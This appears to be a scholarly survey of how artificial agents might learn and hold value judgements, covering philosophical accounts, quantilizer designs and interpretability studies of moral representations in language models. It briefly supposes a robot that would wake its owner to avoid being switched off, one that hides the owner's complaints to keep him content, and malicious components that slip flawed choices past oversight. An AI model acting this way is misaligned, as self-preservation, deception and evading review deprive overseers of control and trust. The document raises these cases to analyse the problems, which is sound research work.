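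Pollock's account has a large gap as a theory of justification, because his correction removes only likings that depend on factual mistakes. If a careless designer built a robot that enjoyed the sound of groaning, it could know everything about its owner's distress and still value the sound. This would probably not trouble Pollock, who set out to explain how evaluation works and not what is really valuable. His way of adding up value is also awkward, because the total runs until the agent stops functioning. A robot that likes its situation by 2 units an hour therefore values another ten hours of operation at 20 units, and would be willing to wake its owner up to five times to avoid being switched off.

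### Reward as evidence about values

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, propose that reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure and displeasure, is evidence for people's beliefs about their own values and is distinct from the values themselves. People often say things like "I thought I wanted that, but it was disappointing when I got it". Wentworth and Lorell take this to show that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them.

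In their example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys the taste, and concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and lowers his estimate. When he hears that they are healthy, he raises it again without any new feeling, because he already values health. Finally, he thinks about his disgust and decides that it was a reflex, not evidence about whether he should eat the larvae. He has explained the disgust away, as people stop treating a fire alarm as a sign of fire when they learn that somebody is testing it.

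Conditionalisation shows how a feeling can support an evaluative belief and how later information can remove that support. Suppose a person's credence that eating larvae goes against their values is 0.5, and they expect to feel disgust with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. Feeling disgusted raises their credence to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. If they then learn that the thought of squirming insects would have disgusted them with probability 0.9 in either case, their credence should go back to 0.5.

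Wentworth and Lorell improve on Pollock by allowing that a feeling can be misleading even when the agent has all its facts right. The diner has no false beliefs about the larvae, so Pollock's correction would leave his disgust in place.

But if the disgust is misleading evidence, it must misrepresent some real values, and it is not clear what those are. They might be a stable pattern in the diner's brain that underlies most of his rewards. In that case he has learned a fact about his own psychology, and the bridge in the title leads only to a belief about what he values. They might instead be whatever he would endorse after careful reflection. Then reward is just one of the things he reflects on, and we need to know what makes reflection good. If the real values are what is actually good, the 0.8 and the 0.1 are a bridge assumption, which needs support from something other than his feelings.

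Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, distinguishes the question of what a person values from the question of what she should value, which are easy to confuse. Her reward system or what she would actually do might answer the first question, but he thinks no such fact settles the second. He worries that many methods for teaching values to machines answer only the first.

The problem is worse for a robot, because someone designed its reward signal. A robot that dismisses a penalty as an error must have a view about what the signal was meant to track. If that view is wrong, the robot may dismiss the penalties its designer most wanted it to notice.

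### Fixed principles and bad teachers

A designer who doesn't trust feelings could give the robot a few principles that no experience can overturn. Olson (2025) argues in *A Formal Theory of Norms* that agents that learn norms from people need such principles. Olson had already worked on combining testimony to find out what a society believes, and the 2025 work deals with what the agent should do if the society is wrong.

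The argument uses a character called Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese. If it turned out to be, Joe's belief would be true, but he wouldn't know that it was, because he would have believed the joke even if it were false. Olson thinks that an agent trained only on people's moral verdicts is in the same position. If its trainers had been tired, joking or malicious, it would have learned the opposite. Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but the agent can't check its moral beliefs this way, because no sensor detects norms. Olson thinks that an argument about norms can end only in principles that both sides accept, and calls these moral axioms. Olson also assumes that at least some norms are objectively true.

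The agent combines the axioms with its knowledge of the world. From "harming is impermissible" and "driving drunk causes harm", it infers that driving drunk is impermissible. The same axiom would permit driving drunk in a video game where crashes hurt nobody. The agent keeps a separate record of what people around it believe. It adopts any verdict it can derive from the axioms, and otherwise goes along with local opinion.

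Olson tested this on 109 actions taken from studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. Of these, 34 were moral cases, such as hitting someone, and 75 were conventional, such as eating with one's fingers. The program had seven axioms. Six prohibited harming, lying, unfairness, breaking agreements, restricting people's freedom and cutting off access to necessary resources, and the seventh required helping. In a "Normal World", the program learned ordinary norms and got all 109 right, with or without the axioms. In an "Inverted World", its teachers reversed every norm, telling it, for example, "You should hit people."

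| Result in the Inverted World | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral cases judged correctly | 28 of 34 | 0 of 34 |
| Cases that depend on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Cases that depend on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Local conventions adopted | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms kept the program from learning most of the bad lessons and hardly interfered with harmless ones. It learned, for example, that one should slurp soup from the bowl. The only convention it rejected was talking back to a teacher, because its database linked doing so to harm.

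All six moral failures involved helping, and the program's logic caused them. A ban on a general kind of act covers specific acts of that kind, so a ban on harming includes a ban on hitting. A specific obligation implies a more general one, but not the reverse. A duty to help somebody doesn't imply a duty to help this injured person, since helping someone else would also fulfil it. The program therefore couldn't rebut teachers who said that one shouldn't help the injured. Olson suggests replacing the general duty with more specific ones, or having the agent work out what harm would follow if it did nothing.

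These numbers are good evidence that axioms can filter what an agent learns, but weaker evidence that the filter would work elsewhere. The test covered the same 109 actions as the lessons. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the program's background knowledge. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an action was moral or conventional, Olson changed the label to fit the axioms.

The experiment also couldn't test whether the axioms were true. Olson raises the objection that they are just more testimony, from whoever typed them in. If that person had been joking or malicious, the program would have learned the opposite, so it seems to be as lucky as Gullible Joe. Olson replies that a few abstract principles are more likely to be right than a large set of particular verdicts, especially if the people choosing the principles ignore their own place in society, but is not sure that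 this answers the objection.

Stating the agent's principles as seven axioms at least makes the designer's job easier, because many people can check them, which nobody could do with millions of training examples. But even a principle that looks safe can lead to bad advice. For example, the first axiom implies that ordinary surgery is wrong, because a surgeon harms a patient by cutting him open. Olson proposes that the agent could treat its conclusions as reasons for or against an act and leave the final judgement to a person. That person's judgement about a particular case could then outweigh the axioms, so they would no longer be fixed in practice.

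### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls called one method for settling conflicts between principles and judgements about cases "reflective equilibrium". A person looks for principles that account for her judgements. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may change either one, since no belief is immune from revision, and she continues until everything fits together. On this view, her beliefs are justified by how well they support one another, and no class of beliefs has to support all the rest.

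Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun (2021) turned the method into an algorithm in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Their agent has commitments, which are the sentences it currently accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles that should account for them. It scores each combination in three ways:

- Account: how well the theory's consequences match the commitments.
- Systematicity: how much the theory implies, given how few principles it contains.
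- Faithfulness: how many of its original commitments the agent has kept.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the model's standard weights give:

total = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

The agent first keeps its commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest total. Then it keeps that theory fixed and picks the best commitments. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. No step can lower the total and the number of combinations is finite, so the process eventually stops. It may stop at a combination that the agent can't improve by changing only the theory or only the commitments, even though a better combination exists.

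Suppose the household robot begins with three judgements about parcels: it is wrong to wake the owner for one, wrong to wake the baby, and fine to wake the guest. The only general principle it considers is "it is wrong to wake anyone for a parcel". Used as a theory, this principle contradicts the judgement about the guest, which carries a penalty of 1. It also goes beyond the robot's commitments, because the robot hasn't yet accepted the principle, and this adds a penalty of 0.3. The model divides the total penalty by the number of sentences, here four, and subtracts the square of the result from 1. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3 / 4)², or 0.89. A single principle has the maximum systematicity of 1, and the robot hasn't changed any commitments, so the total score is 0.96. A theory that only listed the three judgements would fit them better but would score 0.86 in total.

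The robot therefore adopts the principle. In the second step, it accepts the principle as a commitment and decides that waking the guest is wrong too. This raises account to 1 and lowers faithfulness only to 0.94. The total is now 0.99, and the process stops. Most people would call this moral progress, because the robot has noticed that it was treating the guest unfairly.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun ran computer simulations of their model of reflective equilibrium. They found that the method could be carried out consistently, and that adjusting commitments and theory to each other can improve the commitments, as the method's supporters had claimed.

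But suppose the robot had begun with the reverse of each judgement. It thinks it is fine to wake the owner or the baby for a parcel, and wrong to wake the guest. The principle it considers is "it is fine to wake anyone for a parcel". Every number in the calculation is the same as before. The robot gives up its one considerate judgement and ends with a total of 0.99.

The standard objection to coherence as a source of justification is that a set of judgements can fit together perfectly and still be wrong. Agents that start with different intuitions may also reach different conclusions, even about questions that seem to have an objective answer. A supporter of coherence could require the robot to consider more facts, such as what being woken does to babies, but this helps only if the robot already has some judgement that makes those facts matter. She could also say that some initial judgements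 deserve more trust than others, but then the justification comes partly from something other than coherence.

Demski objects instead that coherence theories tend to fail in the details because they take a particular measure of coherence for granted. The weights in this model illustrate the problem. After adopting the principle, the robot changes its mind about the guest only because the designer gave account a larger weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness had the larger weight, the robot would still believe that waking the guest is fine. The robot can revise any of its judgements, but it has no way to assess whether its weights are right.

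### Correction at every level

Demski wants an agent to be able to question its standards as well as its judgements. His research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, takes the way children learn language as its model and draws several requirements from it.

An agent should be able to learn from imperfect feedback. If a robot conditionalises on "waking the owner was wrong", its credence in that sentence goes to 1 and can never come down. Demski prefers methods that specify only how strong a piece of evidence is. Suppose the robot has credence 0.5 that waking the owner was wrong, and treats a scolding as favouring that view by four to one. Its credence then rises to 0.8. If it later gets evidence that favours the opposite view by eight to one, its credence falls to about 0.33.

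Ideally, the robot could also reinterpret feedback it has already received. It might discover that the owner's comments are less reliable just before lunch, or that he sometimes uses "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad". It should then revise what it learned from his earlier remarks.

A second requirement is that the agent not depend on a perfect loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Designers can't specify this measure exactly at any level of learning, but they can give useful guidance at each level. The agent should be able to use all of this guidance and apply what it learns at one level to the others.

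People should also be able to give feedback on how the robot thinks. Suppose it plans to keep its owner happy by hiding his complaints from him. The result may look fine, so the owner needs a way to object to the reasoning. A simple Bayesian learner handles such objections badly. Suppose it assigns a credence of 0.6 to an honest way of reasoning and 0.2 to each of two similar deceptive ones. If the designer rules out one of the deceptive ones, the learner rescales the rest, and its credence in the other deceptive one rises from 0.2 to 0.25 when it should have fallen. Demski adds that the part of the system that learns from these objections must be open to objections too, or the same problem will reappear there.

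### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketches a design based on quantilizers to show that these requirements aren't hopeless. An ordinary optimiser looks for the action with the highest value, which is dangerous if its value function contains a mistake. A quantilizer has a value function, a "safe" distribution of actions that are unlikely to be disastrous, and a percentage. It ranks the actions in the safe distribution by value, keeps that top percentage of the distribution, and picks an action from it at random.

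For example, the safe distribution might be the actions a careful butler would take, and the robot might pick from the 10 per cent it ranks highest. If one in 10,000 of the butler's actions would be disastrous, the robot's chance of choosing a disaster is at most one in 1,000, however bad its value function is. This protection depends on the distribution really being safe.

The robot still needs to get its value function, safe distribution and percentage from somewhere. In Demski's design, other quantilizers choose them:

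1. Each candidate is a package that contains an action, a value function, a safe distribution and a percentage.
2. The system draws three packages at random. It uses the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the percentage from the third to build a quantilizer.
3. This quantilizer selects a new package.
4. The system repeats the process with the new packages until further rounds no longer change how likely each package is.
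5. It draws one package from the final distribution, and the robot performs the action in it.

The final distribution is stationary, meaning that another round would not change it. Different starting distributions can lead to different stationary ones, which lets people steer the system. If someone objects to a package, the system lowers its credence in starting distributions that tend to produce it. The objection could be to an action, a value function, or how a value function judges other value functions. A value function can also inspect the code of other packages and give a low rating to any that look suspicious.

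*Learning Normativity* acknowledges that its design fails to make feedback reinterpretable. Somebody has to decide how to translate each comment into a change in the robot's credences, and that change is permanent. If the robot later learned that the owner's comments before lunch were unreliable, it couldn't undo their effects.

Demski also came to doubt that the design allows feedback on the whole process. Suppose most of the starting packages are malicious. They could select packages that look innocent but contain subtle, dangerous flaws, and then disappear from the distribution before anyone objected. The designer could remove them from the starting distribution one at a time, but the system would learn nothing general from this, because no earlier quantilizer had selected them. Demski considers having the system assign its credences directly to stationary distributions, but he doesn't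 know how to find those without running code that might be malicious.

### What would the corrections converge on?

In a comment on *Normativity*, the reader Bunthut argues that a system that can revise everything has nothing to hold it to rational standards, so it could end up believing anything that is physically possible. Demski answers by comparing his goal to a programmable computer, which has fixed hardware but can run almost any program. He would keep some fixed learning machinery, provided it let the agent learn any particular way of choosing between hypotheses. This is a sensible compromise, but it means the agent can't revise quite everything.

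The analogy with language raises another doubt. In a 2021 review of the agenda, a reviewer signing as Jérémy points out that language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. Newspapers and novels follow different standards, and a writer who improves by one standard may get worse by the other. If morality is like this, an agent could get better at following many different sets of norms without getting closer to any one correct answer. Jérémy also warns that agents that examine themselves may not all reach the same conclusions about norms. Demski might reply that he has described a research problem, not a solution, and Jérémy accepts this.

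Demski later suggested a way for judgements to correct one another without any of them being final. He compares them to traders in a market, where the price someone pays for a share is both a prediction about later prices and evidence about whether earlier prices were right. Moral intuitions could work the same way. The intuition that it is wrong to wake a sick guest for a parcel counts against a theory that permits doing so, but it can also lose credibility if it conflicts with enough other judgements.

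Logical induction, the method behind this comparison, includes one trader with unlimited money that buys every proved mathematical statement. Other traders can profit in the long run only by agreeing with the proofs. Nobody has found an equivalent for ethics. Without one, a market of moral judgements has the same weakness as reflective equilibrium, because its conclusions may depend on its starting intuitions.

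Demski accepts that his kind of agent would have to start out able to interpret people's feedback roughly as they meant it. The robot that reads complaints as evidence of harmlessness shows why. If it read a scolding the same way, every attempt to correct it would make it more confident that it had been right to wake him.

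## Whether language models hold evaluative beliefs

Large language models can usually recognise a complaint without being given a bridge assumption. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall that many researchers once expected moral understanding in machines to require a hand-programmed moral theory or a method for learning values from people's choices. Instead, this general training produced models that answer moral questions fluently.

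If the household robot ran on such a model and its owner asked whether it would be wrong to wake a sick guest for a parcel, the robot would probably answer yes. An engineer who inspected the model would find billions of numbers that together produce this answer, but no table entry for waking people and no sentence with a credence attached.

Ma and Valton identify a belief by its role in an agent's reasoning and action. For a value judgement, that suggests four tests:

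- Encoding: something inside the model represents the judgement and affects the answer.
- Stability: the judgement stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing the case.
- Reasons: the model can give reasons that fit the judgement, and the judgement depends on them.
- Action: the judgement affects what the model does when it is in a position to act.

A model might pass these tests for some judgements and fail them for others.

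### Looking for a judgement inside the model

As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers look for a "direction" in these numbers, which is a weighted sum that is high for one kind of sentence and low for another. A classifier based on such a sum is called a linear probe. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported early evidence of a direction that separates true factual statements from false ones.

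In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the hidden states of 14 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that correspond to moral concerns. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They computed the direction for care, for example, by averaging the hidden states for scenarios about care and subtracting the average for scenarios about other concerns or social norms. They applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled and found that the models distinguish the five concerns much as people do. The pattern was already present in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Adding a direction to the hidden state also shifted the models' answers in predictable ways, so the directions do more than correlate with moral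 language.

A direction for care in a model's activations shows that a text is about care. A robot could use it to notice that waking a guest affects her welfare without representing that waking her is bad. The probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) have the same limitation, because they are trained by comparing moral sentences with matched neutral ones.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied the judgement itself more directly. They wrote pairs of short phrases that contrasted something better with something worse, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, others differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group described good or bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know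 the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that passed. They then had 14 open models complete each phrase, with and without the word "morally" at the end.

Liga and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that mattered by copying the output of one attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier words, from the better version into the worse one, or the reverse. They then measured how far the answer moved. In each model, they examined the ten heads that an initial search had identified as moral. These heads accounted for almost the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

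Removing the output of these heads also reduced the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter. Liga and colleagues repeated the test on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral cases labelled by people. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

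This is good evidence that the models encode evaluation, but the heads are not specific to morality. They respond similarly to a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. Without the word "morally", they even carried the same share for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person. The models also have information about which standard applies. When asked what a pair was "a matter of", they ranked the annotators' standard highest 81 to 92 per cent of the time. But removing the direction for the moral standard weakened the moral preference by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested. So the models seem to represent "better or worse" with the same components for different kinds of norm, and to add a little information about which kind is involved.

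Liga and colleagues also found that many internal features that looked moral responded mainly to the word "morally". Similarly, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five ethical frameworks in six models and found that the probes relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Only some of the probes transferred between frameworks. For example, probes for deontology partly worked on questions about virtue, but probes for common-sense morality failed badly on questions about justice.

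*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* suggests how models could represent ethical frameworks separately while using shared machinery. In 13 open models, it finds a small "endorsement" subspace, a set of related directions, in which each of six moral systems has its own direction, though one system's direction can partly substitute for another's. Base models already contain this subspace, and training on example answers reshapes it.

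### Do models mark moral claims as true?

On a cognitivist view, "waking her is wrong" expresses a belief, just as "the message is urgent" does. A model that worked this way might represent true moral claims with the same direction in its activation space as true factual ones.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) seem to have found that a probe trained only on empirical facts can also sort ethical items. They trained probes on five kinds of item: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of item. Probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four.

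But most of the ethical items are reports of behaviour, such as "I told the jury the correct information", rather than claims about right and wrong. They are sorted by whether people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical. The shared direction might mark truth or something looser, such as being correct or acceptable. A sentence like "it was wrong to lie to the jury" could separate these possibilities. It is a true claim about a bad act, so it should score high on a direction for truth and low on a direction for approval of the act.

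Even with the right sentences, the result could depend on which layer researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The probes were nearly perfect on the original statements from the fourth layer onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. They worked on both the original and negated statements only in the middle layers.

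A direction that predicts truth may also have little effect on a model's answers. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the hidden states of a smaller model while it answered factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers slightly more, but the direction common to all kinds made it favour them slightly less. They did not test moral questions this way.

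### Rewording the case

Smith distinguished how confident a person is in a value judgement from how well that confidence holds up. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) measures something like both. It reports the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict.

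The models differed in how often they repeated themselves. For 200 posts, the researchers asked each model the same question 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of its verdicts:

NE = −Σ pₖ × ln pₖ / ln 5, summed over the five verdicts

Here pₖ is the proportion of answers that gave verdict k. The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if the model spreads them evenly over the five verdicts. If 14 of 15 answers agree and one differs, the result is about 0.15. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043, Claude 0.055, Qwen 0.093 and DeepSeek 0.157, so all four usually repeated their verdicts.

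A model can repeat a verdict consistently without being confident in it. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0.4. At that setting, a model that would normally choose one of two verdicts with probability 0.6 chooses it with probability 0.73, because a low temperature exaggerates any existing preference.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model rewrite the posts while keeping the moral conflict the same. Removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed the verdict in 7.5 per cent of cases. This is hardly more than chance, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of posts when nothing had changed. Retelling the posts from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. The retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary and came with different instructions,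 so the point of view may not explain the whole effect.

The instructions mattered even more. In a sample of 1,200 cases, the researchers varied how they asked for the verdict, for example by requesting the explanation first. Agreement between the structured formats was 67.6 per cent, and a model gave the same verdict under all three ways of asking in only 35.7 per cent of cases. This is a serious problem for inferring beliefs from answers. If the robot blames the guest when it gives its verdict first and the owner when it explains itself first, we have no more reason to treat one answer as its belief than the other.

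The instability was greatest in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed no one. The less consistently a model answered when it judged the same post repeatedly, the more often rewording that post changed its verdict. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had firm judgements about clear cases and weak ones about hard cases. People may behave similarly, but the experiment did not test people on the reworded posts.

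### When a verdict ought to change

A judgement should survive rewording, but it should also respond to morally relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed the descriptions in three ways. One made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. For each change, they measured a shift:

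shift = P(rule-breaking option, changed case) − P(rule-breaking option, original case)

They estimated each probability from 60 answers, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options. This averages out much of the sensitivity to format that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

In the original cases, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all of them shifted towards breaking it after each kind of change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favoured the rule at the start shifted about as much as those that did not. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive than their predecessors, but newer open models, such as the Llama and DeepSeek families, were more sensitive.

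Whether these shifts count for or against stable judgement depends on what prompted them. Many people think that we owe more to our families than to strangers, so a model that responds to family ties may be responding to a reason. A vivid description of screams is harder to defend as a reason if the suffering was just as bad in the plainer version. Making the benefits explicit falls in between, because it might supply information the model lacked or merely draw attention to information it already had.

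A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios allows some comparison with the models. People's verdicts shifted by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotional description and 8.3 for explicit benefits, whereas most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original cases did not reliably shift in the same cases as people did. GPT-4o-Mini had one of the highest rates of agreement, at 65 per cent, but its shifts for relationships correlated with people's at only 0.28.

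### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared people's and models' reasons for their verdicts. Three people and seven models judged each of 500 items selected from ETHICS, and on many items they also chose from a list of principles, such as harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent of items.

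Agreement about principles was much lower. The researchers measured it by Jaccard overlap, the number of principles both sides chose divided by the number either chose. If one side cites harm and respect, and the other cites harm and promise-keeping, the overlap is 1/3. On common-sense cases, the overlap between people and models averaged 0.35.

The overlap between people and models, at 0.35, was modestly lower than the 0.42 overlap among people, and the 0.35 also includes four weaker open models. The three leading models overlapped with one another far more, at 0.69. Their moral vocabulary seems more uniform than the annotators', which may reflect similar training.

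Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic. Their June 2026 paper re-examines MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which philosophers wrote a checklist of considerations for each of many dilemmas. Models wrote an analysis of each dilemma, and an automated judge checked how many of the considerations each analysis mentioned. Leading models did surprisingly badly. Zhu and Lazar suspected that they scored low because a good essay doesn't mention everything relevant, so they asked the models to write checklists instead.

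| Model | Score for its checklist | Score for its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The scores measure how much of the philosophers' checklists each model covered, weighted by importance. They support the claim that leading models can identify most of the considerations experts think are relevant. However, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing checklists but did far worse at writing essays. Either small models are also excellent at recognising moral reasons, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, or the checklist measure is so easy that it doesn't distinguish strong models from weak ones.

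Zhu and Lazar also found that the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the philosophers' did. GPT-5.4 helped to decide which considerations were unique, and its own checklists had the highest ratio, at 4.44, so the 2.26 figure needs checking with another judge. Their criticism of the original benchmark is stronger. 44 per cent of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and rewriting those checklists to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

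Both studies concern the reasons a model can state. As Machidon and colleagues acknowledge, a stated reason may not be what caused the verdict. An engineer could test this by changing the fact the model cites. If the robot says it would be wrong to wake the guest because she is ill, it should become more willing to wake her when she is well. If its answer stays the same, her illness was probably not the reason, or not the only one. Sauter and Schirmer's experiment similarly changes one consideration at a time, but they did not take the considerations from the models' explanations.

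### From verdicts to actions

Most of this research measures how models answer questions about imagined cases. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) found signs of structured moral principles in models' choices, but warned that survey responses may not match real decisions, for models or for people.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers. They found that larger models' choices fitted such a function more closely. This is evidence that the models' preferences form a pattern, but an observer ascribes the fitted function to the model, which can behave as if it had a utility function without storing one. A model's preferences also need not be judgements. The robot might always choose the owner's sleep over a prompt delivery without representing sleep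 as good.

The choices in this kind of study are also answers to questions, so they may depend on the format of the questions as much as the verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study did. An observer would need to check that the same function predicts answers to differently worded questions, and then that it predicts what the model does when nobody asks for its preferences.

Experiments that intervene on hidden states offer better evidence of causation. Yu and colleagues changed moral answers by adding moral directions, and Sauter and Schirmer found a direction that makes a model more or less sensitive to context. These results connect something inside the model to its verdicts, but they leave open whether the verdicts affect anything else.

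A language model's verdict can affect more behavior when the model is part of a language agent, a larger program that stores observations, makes plans and carries them out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The program saves each agent's observations and goals as English sentences, and the language model uses the most relevant ones to write the next day's plan. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

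A household robot could work in the same way. If its memory contained the sentence "waking people is bad", the model would read it before planning. The connection between judgement and action, which an engineer had to add to the original robot, would come from the model's general ability to use what it reads. To test that connection, researchers could ask a language agent for its verdict on a case, put it in that situation without mentioning morality, and see whether it acts on the verdict. They could then argue the agent into a different verdict and see whether its action changes too. None of the studies of moral verdicts described above did this.

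### Own judgement or forecast of people

A model that learned from human text could answer moral questions by predicting what people would say. Its "yes, it would be wrong" would then express a belief about what people value. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) raises this problem even for factual questions, where probes for truth probably capture a mixture of what is true and what people widely believe.

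Language models are good at recognising other people's values. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) asked three models which moral concerns were present in more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and passages of news, and estimated the right answers from the annotations of nearly 700 people, allowing for how reliable each annotator was. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19.4 per cent of the moral concerns, while people missed 52.7 per cent. This tests knowledge of the values people express, which a model could have without holding those values, just as someone who thinks nothing is sacred can still tell that another person is appealing to sanctity.

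High scores on moral benchmarks are also ambiguous. The labels come from people, so a model that matches them may share people's judgements or may only predict them. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 items from ETHICS and treats their human labels as a working reference, not as objective moral truth.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce a system that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature but have no measurements of sunshine. Correct feedback on temperature equally rewards a system that reports what it believes and one that gives whatever answer the developers would rate as true.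 The two systems give different answers only on questions that the developers can't check, so more feedback of the same kind cannot guarantee that a model reports its own judgement.

Their theorem is about facts, and applying it to values requires assuming that the model has moral judgements to report. A model that reports its own moral judgement gets the same ratings as one that reports what its raters would approve of, whenever those two reports match. But the model may have no moral judgement apart from its forecast of what the raters would approve of.

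Ying and colleagues have a method for separating a model's first answer from what a user wants to hear. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again, adding that the user had relevant expertise and believed a particular answer. They collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths barely detected these switches, scoring about 0.55. Probes trained on every kind of truth except the ethical kind did better, scoring 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller model, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Training a model to be an assistant therefore seems to move its internal representation of agreement with the user further from those of other kinds of falsehood.

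Researchers could do the same with moral questions, although they would have no correct answers to check against. Experiments on the model's internals would be more informative. The attention heads that Liga and colleagues identified affect how a model completes "waking her is", and researchers could test whether removing them has the same effect on "most people think that waking her is". If the two completions always changed together, there would be little reason to credit the model with a judgement of its own. If an intervention could reverse the first completion without changing the second, the model would have at least two separate states, and the one behind the first completion would be a candidate for a first-order value judgement.

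Some behaviour hints at a difference between making moral judgements and predicting other people's. The leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts and with the human majority on 88 to 89 per cent, so some of their departures from the majority are probably shared. These shared departures could reflect moral views that the models hold in common or a common error in predicting people. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding "most people I talked to say I overreacted" made the models blame the narrator more. A model predicting public opinion would do that, but so would one that makes its own judgement and sensibly treats other people's opinions as evidence.

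A judgement learned from other people is no less one's own. Children learn most of their moral views from others, and we don't say that they are only predicting their parents. Whether a learner holds a judgement or only predicts other people's depends on whether her judgement can differ from her prediction, as it does when a child decides that her parents are wrong.

### Anthropic's aim for moral uncertainty

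Some developers have described how they want their models to make moral judgements. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones. It also asks Claude to keep calibrated uncertainty across ethical views and to adjust its principles and intuitions to fit each other, much as in reflective equilibrium. The constitution therefore describes credences in value judgements as well as good behaviour.

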